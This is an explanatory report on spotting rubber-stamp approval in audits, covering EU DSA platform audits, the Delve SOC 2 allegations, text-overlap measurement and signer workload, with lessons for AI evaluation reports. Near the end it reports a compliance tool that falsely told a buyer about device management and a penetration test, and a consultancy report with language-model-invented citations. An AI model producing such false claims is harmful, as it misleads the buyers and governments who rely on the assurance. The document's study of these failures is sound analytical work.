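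Comparing opinions on the same obligation across all the platforms comes closer to comparing similar cases. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) compared the first-round opinions on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce risks to society such as harm to public health or civic debate. Most opinions were "positive" or "positive with comments", and the comments mostly asked for clearer policies or better documentation. For example, platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact. KPMG at AliExpress, Deloitte at Booking.com and EY at Google Search each recommended clearer rules on when to do this, but none said that the company should already have done one for a particular feature.

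FTI, auditing X, was the only auditor to issue negative opinions on these articles. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X told FTI that it had assessed the data risks separately, but failed to produce that assessment. The Commission was already investigating X. It was also investigating AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, whose auditors declined to give an opinion. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that fear of liability also plays a part. FTI reached a conclusion in circumstances where the other firms would not, and the quality of their clients can't explain that difference.

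Agreement between auditors can be just as hard to interpret. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined eight platforms popular with influencers and found that all eight had passed the rule on disclosing paid promotion, even though their auditors understood the rule differently and tested it with varying rigour. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on recommendation algorithms, minors and advertising, and found inconsistent methods and outcomes, and little technical depth. It also cites research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts, although those accounts had never commented. An auditor who checked only that TikTok supplied explanations could have honestly passed it without noticing that some were false.

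### What changed in the later audits

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of audits, in which auditors reported on 23 platforms and search engines. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it is partly reviewing its own work. Nineteen of the 23 received a negative overall opinion, but of the opinions on individual obligations, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. The auditors can therefore look very severe or very lenient, depending on whether the reader counts whole reports or single obligations.

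Opinions varied considerably by obligation. In 43% of reports, the auditor gave a negative opinion on the duty to notify users promptly of moderation decisions and tell them how to appeal. No report contained a negative opinion on the duty to give researchers access to data, which KPMG attributes partly to limited testing and continuing investigations. Zornetta notes that in the first round, FTI passed X on researchers' access to its public data even though the Commission had issued preliminary charges that X was failing to provide it. FTI may therefore have been too generous on data access, although it was unusually critical on another set of obligations.

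Negative opinions on single obligations fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. Some of the drop is probably real improvement, because platforms had a year to act on their auditors' recommendations. The Google (2025) audit report on Google Play has a separate category for partial compliance that the company remedied, either under its plan to implement the previous audit or during the period under examination. Other auditors could easily copy this category, which creates a public record of corrections.

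At X, the adverse findings went away after the company changed auditors. Albert reports that X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35 and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. FTI had found X non-compliant with nine obligations, whereas KPMG found no negative opinion on any single obligation in BDO's report. BDO's overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations. Correction can't explain the change on Articles 34 and 35, since X had declined to correct anything there.

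Wikipedia's results moved the other way. In the first round, Holistic AI passed it on all 77 applicable obligations, a record that could raise suspicion of routine approval. In the second round, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions of any platform. It had apparently kept the same auditor, since Albert's review lists only X and AliExpress as having changed theirs, so Holistic AI was evidently willing to fail this client. The size of the change is less certain, because Holistic AI's second report gave one opinion per article and KPMG applied each opinion to every obligation in that article, so a single failure could count several times.

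Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that some platforms had not yet published their third-round documents by 1 December. In its own documents, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive users to less safe alternatives and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI has now reported serious failures at both X and Pornhub, which are very different companies, so its findings on X are less likely to be peculiar to that client.

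## What do shared templates and repeated wording show?

Two reports by the same signer can share most of their sentences even if she examined both systems carefully. A standard may prescribe the wording, or she may have had no reason to describe the same method differently. Repetition is evidence of routine approval mainly in passages that should depend on the system being evaluated.

### Why signers use templates

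A template helps the signer remember what to cover and makes omissions visible. If every report has a heading for tests that the signer planned but couldn't run, readers will notice when it's empty, whereas few would notice if a free-form report left the subject out. Templates also put the same kind of information in the same place, so a reader can compare twenty reports without reading each one in full.

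Brundage and colleagues want AI audit reports to have a standard structure. This would also help readers catch routine approval, because they could much more easily count how often a signer writes "no exceptions" if the entry were always in the same table column.

### Standard text and case-specific text

Standard text is wording that a law, a standard or a firm's template prescribes for every report. Case-specific text covers whatever should vary, such as the tests chosen, results, exceptions and reasoning. In an AI evaluation, the paragraph explaining what a hacking test measures can stay the same for years, but the account of where a particular model got stuck has to be written for that model.

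Financial regulators have tried to make auditors write more that is specific to each audit. Auditors of large US-listed companies must describe any "critical audit matters", the parts of the audit that required especially difficult judgement, and explain how they dealt with them. Many other countries have a similar requirement for "key audit matters". Repeated wording in these descriptions can still be innocent. Two retailers may both have stock that is hard to value, and an auditor may describe the difficulty to both in the same words. It would be stranger if her sample sizes and findings were also the same.

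The two kinds of text in a SOC 2 report have different authors. The report is an accountant's report on a service company's security controls, and business customers often ask for one before they buy software. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the format. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

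| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who should write it | What repeated wording suggests about the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | Auditor | Little, because much of the wording is standard |
| Management's assertion | Company, usually from a template | Almost nothing |
| Description of the system | Company | Little directly, though she should have checked that it was accurate |
| Controls, tests and results | Company lists the controls; auditor writes the tests and results | Most, especially in the results |
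| Other information | Company | Almost nothing |

### The Delve allegations

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In late December 2025, hundreds of its customers received an anonymous email saying that the company had exposed a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer who claims to work for a former customer, later analysed the files and, in *Delve*, accuses the company of writing auditors' conclusions itself and using audit firms that signed whatever it gave them. The company denies this.

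The leak contained 494 draft SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. The same sentence about security software for employees' devices appears in 493 of them. This repetition is weak evidence against the auditors, because the sentence comes from the description of the system, which the company being audited is supposed to write. It does suggest that the descriptions were poor. In the drafts that DeepDelver compared, the passages on cloud hosting differed only in the provider's name.

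The tests and results are more damaging. According to DeepDelver, they were identical in all 259 Type II drafts, which also listed the same four controls as impossible to test for the same reasons:

- The control on responding to security incidents was untestable because there had been no incidents.
- The control on announcing changes to key staff was untestable because there had been no significant changes.
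- The control on deleting a departing customer's data was untestable because no customer had left.
- The control on holding cybersecurity insurance was untestable because there had been no cyber incidents.

The last reason makes no sense, since an auditor can check whether a company has an insurance policy without waiting for an attack. The entry on security incidents is also missing the same word every time. Repeated mistakes are better evidence of copying than repeated correct sentences, because auditors who follow the same standard may independently write the same correct sentence but are unlikely to drop the same word.

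Some drafts contained test results and a favourable opinion before the customer had supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature. The allegations described in IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also include conclusions written before the observation period ended and controls marked effective despite missing evidence.

### Could 259 companies all have kept every customer?

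Suppose each company had a 98% chance of losing no customers during its observation period, which DeepDelver gives as three months. The chance that all 259 companies lost none would be 0.98 to the power of 259, or about 0.5%. For that chance to reach 50%, each company's chance would have to be 99.7%. If each company's chance were 95%, which is still generous for many businesses, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 2 in a million.

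Some of the companies were probably too young to have many customers to lose, but this barely changes the result if 98% is the average, because a mix of companies at 100% and 96% gives roughly the same answer. A better objection is that the 259 drafts may cover fewer than 259 companies, since some rows in the leaked spreadsheet were trial entries with values such as "sdf" and at least one customer had several drafts. With 150 companies, the chance of this result at 98% is 4.8%, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. However, the other three explanations would also have to be true of every company.

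Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* similarly advises buyers, though without calculations, to scrutinise claims of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations. A reader with only one report could not have noticed the problem, because it is not unusual for one start-up to keep all its customers for three months.

Delve's explanation for the rarity of exceptions, which Nwatu gives in *Inside Delve's Trusted Compliance Process*, is that its staff carry out a review and find problems for the customer to fix before the auditor arrives. Such corrections could account for many clean results, but they can't explain why none of the companies lost a customer.

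The arithmetic therefore makes it hard to believe that anyone checked these statements for each company. But the leaked files were drafts, which can contain default text that the auditor is meant to replace, so the case against the auditors depends on whether they replaced it.

### Delve's reply and what is known since

DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports for two customers, Ziina and Cluely, and found that the text differed only in the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet, but gives much less evidence for that. A complete comparison of drafts and signed reports would settle most of the argument about wording. It still wouldn't prove that no auditor had tested anything, since an auditor could run the tests and leave accurate default text unchanged. But for this to explain the repeated statement about departing customers,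 auditors would have to have tested it and found the default text accurate 259 times.

Delve published its first reply on 20 March 2026, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that many customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards, so overlap in structure and language "is expected". It adds that the templates come from auditors, that the customer edits a draft report, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and are the only ones who issue the final report. The point about standards reasonably explains the shared sentence in 493 drafts, but it explains identical test results poorly. The reply also doesn't mention the comparisons of drafts with final reports. Before the scandal became public, Delve had told customers that "no two audit reports are the same". That may be literally true, but a customer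 would have taken it to mean that more than the names and diagrams differed.

In its reply, Delve also denies the charge of fake evidence. It supplied prewritten board minutes, which it calls a starting point for customers to edit. DeepDelver says their own company adopted the minutes for a meeting that never took place. If so, that company was also at fault, and an auditor who weighed the evidence honestly could still have reached a false conclusion.

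Both sides agree that the leak was real. In an email to customers around the new year, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said human error had made public a document with links to draft reports, and assured them that their audit reports were still valid. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he blames an attacker who bought Delve's service under false pretences and extracted its "audit tracking spreadsheet". He calls the posts a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. An attacker's motives are a reason to check for selective quotation, but they don't change what is in the files DeepDelver published.

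In the same statement, Kaushik concedes that Delve "fell short" of its own standard as it grew. He says the company removed some audit firms from its network, offered free re-audits to all active customers and stopped any automation that interacted with audit workflows. Delve also promised to label its templates more clearly and to let customers see its communication with auditors. These steps are consistent with the allegations, but a company that had only lost its customers' trust might take them too. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported in April that Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, had removed it from its public directory. None of this is a finding by a regulator or court that the reports were fraudulent.

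### How accountants now check for copied audits

The AICPA responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. In May 2026, it issued an alert to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the alert warns that some firms produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures because they haven't adapted the work to the client. Audits done this way fail professional standards.

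The alert says that inspecting one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as an implausibly short timetable, may select several audits, often about five, from different partners in the firm. The reviewer then compares them with one another and with the previous year's reports, concentrating on the parts that require judgement about the particular client.

Five reports are enough to catch frequent copying but not occasional copying. If a firm copies half of its audits, a random sample of five has an 81% chance of including at least two copied ones, which the reviewer can then see match. If the firm copies one in five, the chance is only 26%, and a sample of ten raises it to 62%. Five reports are also too few for the argument about departing customers. If each company has a 98% chance of keeping its customers, all five will keep them 90% of the time. A reviewer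 with only a few reports does better to compare their sample sizes and procedures, which should vary even among companies with nothing to report.

Readers of AI reports can use this method too, although the comparison with SOC 2 isn't perfect. SOC 2 auditors apply a familiar checklist to hundreds of small companies, whereas evaluators of the most capable AI models see only a few developers and spend much longer on each. Security certificates for AI products are a closer match, such as the one for AI systems and agents that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced in October 2026. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of such systems (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). If demand grows as it did for SOC 2, those issuing it could face the same pressure to produce reports quickly from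 a common template.

### Measuring how much two reports overlap

Comparing reports by eye is unreliable. DeepDelver found that a longer company name or a larger logo pushed the text onto different pages, so otherwise identical reports looked different. A simple program avoids this problem by comparing overlapping sequences of a few words from each report.

With three-word sequences, "no exceptions were noted in testing" becomes "no exceptions were", "exceptions were noted", "were noted in" and "noted in testing". Do the same to "no exceptions were found in testing", and only the first sequence is shared. The usual measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared sequences by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts together:

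similarity = shared sequences ÷ (sequences in A + sequences in B − shared sequences)

Here the score is 1 ÷ (4 + 4 − 1), or about 0.14. A score of 1 means the two texts contain exactly the same sequences, and 0 means they have none in common.

For whole reports, the score should be calculated both with and without the standard text. Suppose two reports each contain 10,000 distinct sequences, 8,000 of them from a prescribed template.

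| Sequences shared by the two reports | Similarity of the whole reports | Case-specific sequences shared, out of 2,000 each | Similarity without the standard text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 0.74 | 500 | 0.14 |
| 9,900 | 0.98 | 1,900 | 0.90 |

Both pairs look similar until the template is removed. The first pair then has little in common, while the second is still nearly identical in the passages that should have depended on the case.

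The result depends on how the reader identifies the standard text. That text should come from the published standard or from other signers' reports. Deleting everything that appears in all of the signer's own reports would also delete any conclusions she copied into each one, which are the evidence. Other signers' reports can also mislead if those signers use the same software. One leaked Delve draft had a second audit firm's name on the cover but still contained the first firm's licence number. A reader who treated the second firm as an independent comparison would have removed the passages that needed checking.

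Different names, dates and numbers can also make two otherwise identical texts look less similar. Changing a single word can alter five of the five-word sequences being compared. If two texts differ in one word in 20, scattered at random, only 77% of the sequences still match and the similarity falls to 0.63. Replacing every company's name with the same placeholder before the comparison prevents much of this. Numbers that report results should stay as they are, or at least be compared separately, because identical results may be the most important finding.

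Readers should check whether the text changes where the facts have changed. If the developer has added a tool that lets the model browse the web, the section on misuse should be different. High similarity alone doesn't prove routine approval, because two successive models from the same developer may deserve nearly identical reports, and an evaluator such as METR that reviews the same developer repeatedly will naturally reuse text. An inspector who can see the signer's internal files can apply the same check to them. At the audit firm BF Borgers, for example, the US securities regulator found that staff had copied old work papers and changed the dates.

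Separate scores for each part of a report are more informative than a single total, as two of Delve's customers show. Duos Edge replaced the template description with a detailed one of its own, but according to DeepDelver, its draft had the same tests and conclusions as everybody else's, and no tests or conclusions for many of the security measures Duos Edge had described. The software company Lovable used the template description, but its auditor, Prescient Assurance, wrote tests and conclusions specific to Lovable. A total score might have put the two reports close together, although only Lovable's shows signs that the auditor thought about the company.

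### When the law leaves little to judge

New York City's audits of hiring tools are an extreme case of standardisation, in which two careful auditors with the same data should produce the same table. Local Law 144 and the city's rules require the auditor to calculate selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combinations of the two. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

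Near-identical wording therefore tells us almost nothing about whether these auditors exercised judgement. Different numbers don't show judgement either, since a spreadsheet would produce different numbers from different data. A signer can even approve by routine and publish a correct table, because most of the choices are already set by law.

The remaining judgement concerns the data. The auditor can leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of it, and may have to decide how to treat applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The rules also allow audits that pool data from several employers, under certain conditions. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, a ratio of 0.6, and 50 of 100 of each at another, a ratio of 1. In the pooled data it selects 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8, which is just high enough to avoid a warning sign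 under the usual rule of thumb. An auditor who looks at the data instead of only reporting the 0.8 will want to tell the first employer that it has a problem.

A reader should therefore skip the method section of a bias audit and read the explanation of where the data came from and what is missing. If a signer gives the same explanation to employers with very different workforces, it probably came from a template. If the explanation covers an unusual gap in one employer's records, someone must have looked at those records or at least heard about the gap from a person who had.

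### Reports written with language models

Language models weaken the wording test because they can reword a report without anyone reconsidering its conclusions. If a model changes one word in five at random, only about a third of the five-word sequences survive, and the similarity score between the original and the copy falls from 1 to 0.2. A routine approver can therefore request a fresh version of the same favourable report for every client, and the low overlap will wrongly suggest that each case was judged separately. Conversely, careful signers who use the same model to turn their own notes into prose may end up with similar phrases and be mistaken for routine approvers.

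A low overlap score is now much weaker evidence of independent judgement than it was when varying the text took effort. High overlap in test results is still suspicious, but the signers it exposes will increasingly be careless ones, because anyone trying to hide copying could easily have avoided it.

Delve's customers had a tool that used their policies to answer security questionnaires from prospective buyers, and it shows how a model can make generic text look specific. DeepDelver says the tool completed about 70% of one questionnaire and, relying on template policies, falsely told the buyer that the company centrally managed its employees' devices and had undergone a 200-hour penetration test. Kaushik cites the same 70% as evidence that Delve's AI works. The figure may be accurate, but it measures how many questions the tool answered rather than how many it answered correctly. These answers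 came from a company rather than an auditor, but an auditor could generate findings from a template in the same way.

Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, argues that large firms' recent failures to control AI's fabrications support wider doubts about its use in auditing. In the best-known case, in 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of a fee of A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for an assurance review of the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. The errors show that nobody had checked those references before the firm delivered the report, though they don't prove that nobody weighed the evidence. The government department said that the review's substance and recommendations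 were unchanged.

An overlap score would have missed the invented references because they weren't copied from other text. An academic noticed them because he knew the field. Checking whether a specific detail is true takes more work than comparing phrases, but a model can't pass that check just by changing the wording.

Readers can also compare the claims in the reports instead of their wording. They can list each report's tests, sample sizes, exceptions and reasons for leaving something untested, then count how often each combination recurs. If a language model had reworded each of the 259 Delve drafts differently, all of them would still have included the claim that no customer had left. A signer could tell the model to vary the claims too, but then some would have to be false, and readers could catch those by checking a customer list or test log.

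## How does the number of reports affect the signer's judgement?

Someone who works 1,600 hours a year can spend 40 hours on each of 40 reports, but only 4 hours on each of 400. Four hours may be enough to check the arithmetic in a bias audit, but not to read a developer's security documents, test its model and work out what the results mean. A very large number of reports can therefore rule out careful work. But a signer can spend 40 hours on a report without ever doubting its conclusion, so a small number doesn't prove that the work was careful.

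### How long does a credible report take?

The minimum credible time is the time needed to complete only the steps required for the conclusion to depend on the evidence. The table gives invented times for these steps in a modest safety test of one AI product. An evaluation of a leading developer's newest model would take far longer.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Decide which claims to test, and how | 4 |
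| Read the company's documents | 8 |
| Set up and run 300 automated tests | 4 |
| Read 60 of the resulting transcripts, at 8 minutes each | 8 |
| Investigate unexpected results | 6 |
| Write the report and deal with the company's comments | 6 |
| Second review by a colleague | 4 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Repetition makes some of these tasks quicker. If the signer reuses her plan, test suite and template, she might halve the time for planning, set-up and writing, which would bring the total down to 33 hours. The rest of the work depends on the new case. If she gets down to 4 hours, she must have skipped some of that work or given it to somebody else.

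Passing it on is legitimate, so the number of reports means little until the reader knows how many people worked on them:

hours per report = people × 1,600 × share of their time spent on reports ÷ number of reports

A team of ten that spends 80% of its time on 400 reports has 32 hours for each, which is close to the minimum in the example. The person who signs all 400 still has at most 4 hours for each. She can exercise judgement in that time by reading the exceptions and questioning the staff who did the tests, but only if they tell her about the problems they found.

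Automation also makes a short reading time harder to interpret. Suppose software reads all 300 transcripts and gives a person the ten most suspicious. The person then reads for 80 minutes instead of 8 hours, and may catch more failures. But if the software can't recognise some kind of failure, it will miss that kind in every report the signer produces. The report's reader needs to know which steps the software did and whether anyone tested it on known failures.

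Deadlines can also leave a signer with less time per report than her yearly average. A signer who finishes 20 of her 40 reports in the same four weeks has only about 6 hours for each of those 20.

### Fatigue and the previous case

A signer's judgement can get worse well before the workload requires an impossible number of hours. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Camden County in New Jersey and Lake County in Illinois. They compared each inspector's visits to the same establishment, so differences between strict and lenient inspectors, or between clean and dirty kitchens, could not explain the results.

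Inspectors recorded about 3% fewer violations for each inspection they had already done that day, or about 12% fewer by the fifth inspection. They also recorded 5% fewer when the visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for the exact hour.

The inspectors' workloads were not heavy. The *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* shows that they did three or fewer inspections on about 82% of the days when they did any, and that an average inspection lasted 63 minutes. The researchers also checked whether inspectors saved the easy places for last, and found that the visits at risk of running late were, if anything, to places with worse records.

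Ibanez and Toffel found this decline only in minor violations, however, with no evidence that the time of day affected the number of critical violations, which contribute more directly to illness. Tired inspectors apparently still report dangerous faults but leave out some smaller ones. If AI evaluators behave similarly, reports written close to a deadline should contain fewer minor findings, and readers could check this by comparing reports by date.

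Each violation an inspector recorded at one establishment also raised the number recorded at the next, unrelated one by about 1.5%. This effect did extend to critical violations, and it was just as large when a night had passed between the two visits. A series of clean kitchens therefore seems to make an inspector less demanding at the next one.

The effect can also run in the opposite direction. Ibanez and Toffel cite work by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue in which judges, loan reviewers and baseball umpires were more likely to decide favourably just after deciding unfavourably. In both cases, something other than the current evidence influenced the conclusion.

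The published version of the inspection study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, measures fatigue by the time already spent inspecting that day. It estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if scheduling removed the daily effects and doubled the helpful influence of bad previous inspections. That gain is useful, but its modest size also shows that these inspectors were far from routine approval. The study assumes that inspectors may miss violations but never invent them, so it can't show whether the harsher inspections included some unfair citations.

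### Missing defects because they are rare

A signer who sees many systems without defects may start to miss them even when she isn't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when a tool appeared in one image in ten, and 30% when it appeared in one in a hundred.

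Wolfe and colleagues later found that the extra misses came from a change in threshold rather than in the ability to tell the images apart. Several attempts to correct the threshold failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked. The benefit lasted into the next period of rare targets.

The effect also occurs among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

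Suppose the strict signer from the earlier example reviews 1,000 AI systems, of which only 10 are defective. With her usual threshold, she reports 8 of the 10 defects and raises about 50 false alarms. If the rarity of defects makes her demand more evidence, so that her hit rate falls to 60% while her d' stays at 2.5, she reports only 6 defects and raises about 13 false alarms. She makes far fewer mistakes in total, and her clients are probably happier, but she misses 4 defects instead of 2.

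This makes a long favourable record harder to interpret. A low base rate of defects is an innocent explanation for many approvals in a row, but it may also have made the signer worse at noticing the next defect. She could be honest and not know that her threshold has moved.

The 30% figure is not a sound estimate for AI evaluation, since looking at an image for a few seconds is very different from investigating a model for weeks. The closest match to the image task is probably an evaluator reading hundreds of test transcripts, nearly all of them harmless. An evaluator deciding whether a whole model is safe has more time to reconsider, and often sees at least some worrying behaviour in every model.

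### Do busy audit partners do worse work?

In financial auditing, one partner is responsible for each audit and often signs for many clients. *Auditor-in-Charge Characteristics and Going-Concern Reporting* (Sundgren and Svanström, 2014) examined Swedish companies that later went bankrupt. Auditors with more assignments were less likely to have warned that the company might not survive. Like the earlier Swedish study, this one covers only failed companies, so it can't show whether the busy auditors were worse at recognising companies at risk or needed stronger evidence before giving a warning.

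In *What Is the Relationship Between Audit Partner Busyness and Audit Quality?*, however, Goodwin and Wu (2016) generally found no relation between a partner's number of clients and audit quality in Australian data. They argue that partners tend to settle at the number of clients they can handle. A capable partner with good staff takes on more, so she may do as well with 20 clients as a less capable colleague does with 8.

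That explanation fits both results, but it also means we can infer little from the null result about the effect of suddenly giving the capable partner 20 more clients. A rapid rise in a signer's output is therefore more worrying than high but steady output, particularly if the signer hasn't hired anyone.

### BF Borgers

The audit firm BF Borgers grew quickly. Stephen Foley reported in the Financial Times that by 2024 it had the eighth-longest client list of any US audit firm but only 50 staff, 10 of them certified public accountants. Its owner, Benjamin Borgers, had signed more than 140 audit opinions in a year, far more than any other accountant in the country.

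In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) accused the firm and its owner of massive fraud. More than 1,500 company filings relied on the firm's audits and reviews between January 2021 and June 2023. The SEC found that at least 75% of the filings by the firm's 369 clients relied on work that broke professional standards. On Borgers's instructions, staff copied forward work papers that recorded planning meetings and reviews that never happened. According to the law firm Debevoise (2024), the SEC also found that one person applied the sign-offs of the partner, the quality reviewer and the staff within seconds of one another.

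Borgers and the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. They paid a combined $14 million in penalties and accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC.

Could an outsider have worked this out from the numbers? At 1,600 hours a year, 140 opinions left Borgers at most 11 hours for each, which is little for a partner but not impossible. His firm's 50 people could have worked 80,000 hours a year. About 600 filings a year would leave 133 hours for each, and many filings would have needed only a quarterly review, which takes much less work than an audit. Counting only the 10 certified accountants brings it down to 27 hours. (The staff numbers are slightly later than the filings, so these are rough figures.)

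The numbers alone were a good reason to inspect the firm, but they couldn't establish fraud. The US audit regulator had found deficiencies in every Borgers audit it inspected, Foley reported, and Canada's regulator had barred the firm the year before. The contents of the work papers and the times of the sign-offs distinguish an overworked firm from one that had stopped auditing.

### The Cigna doctors

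Sometimes a signer signs so many reports in so little time that they cannot have reviewed each one. Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors employed by the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged mismatches, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. A former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

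One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to an internal spreadsheet. Even if she had done nothing else during two months of full-time work, she would have had less than 8 seconds for each claim. At 1.2 seconds each, she would have spent about 40 hours on them. The 8-second limit depends only on the number of claims, so it holds even if Cigna's time records were wrong.

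Cigna (2023) said the coverage misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In a longer reply, Cigna said that it used the process, PxDx, for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after treatment. It said that it automatically paid 94% of PxDx claims, and that the rejected ones made up less than 1% of all its claims. A doctor's office could appeal a rejection or resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also said that medical directors reviewed the mismatches and had no incentive to reject them.

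The 94% isn't relevant, because software approved those claims and the dispute is about the ones a doctor signed. Cigna says in Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that each of these went to a physician for individual review, in groups of no more than 50. The former doctor also mentioned groups of 50, so the two sides seem to agree on the batch size but disagree about how the claims were reviewed. A review that takes a second or so is long enough to confirm that two codes don't match, but too short to read a patient's records.

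Cigna's better defence is that a fixed rule may need no medical judgement. If a test is useful only for certain diagnoses, software can apply that rule as well as a doctor can. But then the doctor's signature adds only the appearance of a medical opinion, and the rule can't account for an unusual patient. In ProPublica's main example, Cigna refused to pay for a man's vitamin D test as medically unnecessary, even though the test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man had no previously documented deficiency, and only an outside reviewer overturned it. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal, so the number of successful appeals would be a poor measure of how many rejections were wrong.

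No court has decided who is right. A judge allowed part of a class action to proceed, but according to Courthouse News, a ruling at that stage doesn't address the merits. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, proposed that they exchange arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 about whether the case could proceed as a class action.

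An AI evaluator could be in the same position as the Cigna doctors if an automated test suite determines the verdict and a person only signs it. The evaluator should then report that the model passed the suite, without claiming that an expert judged it safe.

### A legal limit on volume

American law limits the workload of cytotechnologists, who examine cervical smears under a microscope for signs of cancer and sign off on slides that are nearly all normal. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal published Walt Bogdanich's investigation into laboratories that missed cancers while overworked staff, some paid by the slide, rushed through far too many slides. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

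Under the resulting regulations, a cytotechnologist may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. Within that maximum, a supervisor must set a limit for each person based on their performance and reassess it every six months. Before reporting results, the laboratory must also rescreen at least 10% of the cases that each person found negative, including some from high-risk patients.

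The second screening helps few of the patients whose abnormal slides were missed. Suppose someone passes 20,000 slides as negative in a year, and 40 of them are abnormal. A random 10% sample will include about 4 of the 40. If the second screener notices 80% of those, the laboratory corrects about 3 mistakes and sends out the other 37. The second screening is mainly useful for discouraging carelessness and identifying poor screeners, but even that takes a long time, because a yearly count of 3 could easily have been 6 by chance. Including more high-risk cases in the sample catches more mistakes.

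Evidence that the limit itself prevented cancers is hard to find, because the same law introduced other controls and laboratories later adopted better slide preparation, computer assistance and tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Studies of workload support having some limit. *Increasing cytotechnologist workload above 100 slides per day using the ThinPrep imaging system leads to significant reductions in screening accuracy* (Elsheikh et al., 2010) reports this drop in accuracy even though a computer selected the parts of each slide to examine.

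Regulators also had to reconsider what counts as a slide when computers began assisting screeners. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine selected, so one person could examine 200 in a day. The result of Elsheikh and colleagues suggests that this allowance is too generous. A cap on AI reports per signer would raise the same difficulty, since updating a report for a slightly altered model takes much less work than a first assessment. If each counted as one report, signers would have an incentive to choose the updates.

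### Practice makes signers better, too

A signer can have too few reports as well as too many. Medicine sets both minimum and maximum volumes. American radiologists must read at least 960 mammograms every two years to remain qualified, and Britain's breast screening programme expects at least 5,000 a year. *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States* (Buist et al., 2011) found that radiologists who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms and detected cancers about as well as those who read fewer.

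The restaurant inspectors also improved with practice. Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors recorded slightly more violations as they accumulated inspections over the years, even though they recorded fewer as the day went on. A signer can therefore gain a lot of experience without signing too many reports in a day.

Experience with one particular client seems to have a different effect. Inspectors returning to an establishment recorded 11% fewer violations than inspectors new to it, after the researchers adjusted for establishments' tendency to improve between inspections. Familiarity may have made the returning inspectors less curious, or more reluctant to criticise people they knew. They may also have become better at recognising harmless oddities, although that explanation is hard to reconcile with the researchers' assumption that inspectors don't record false violations.

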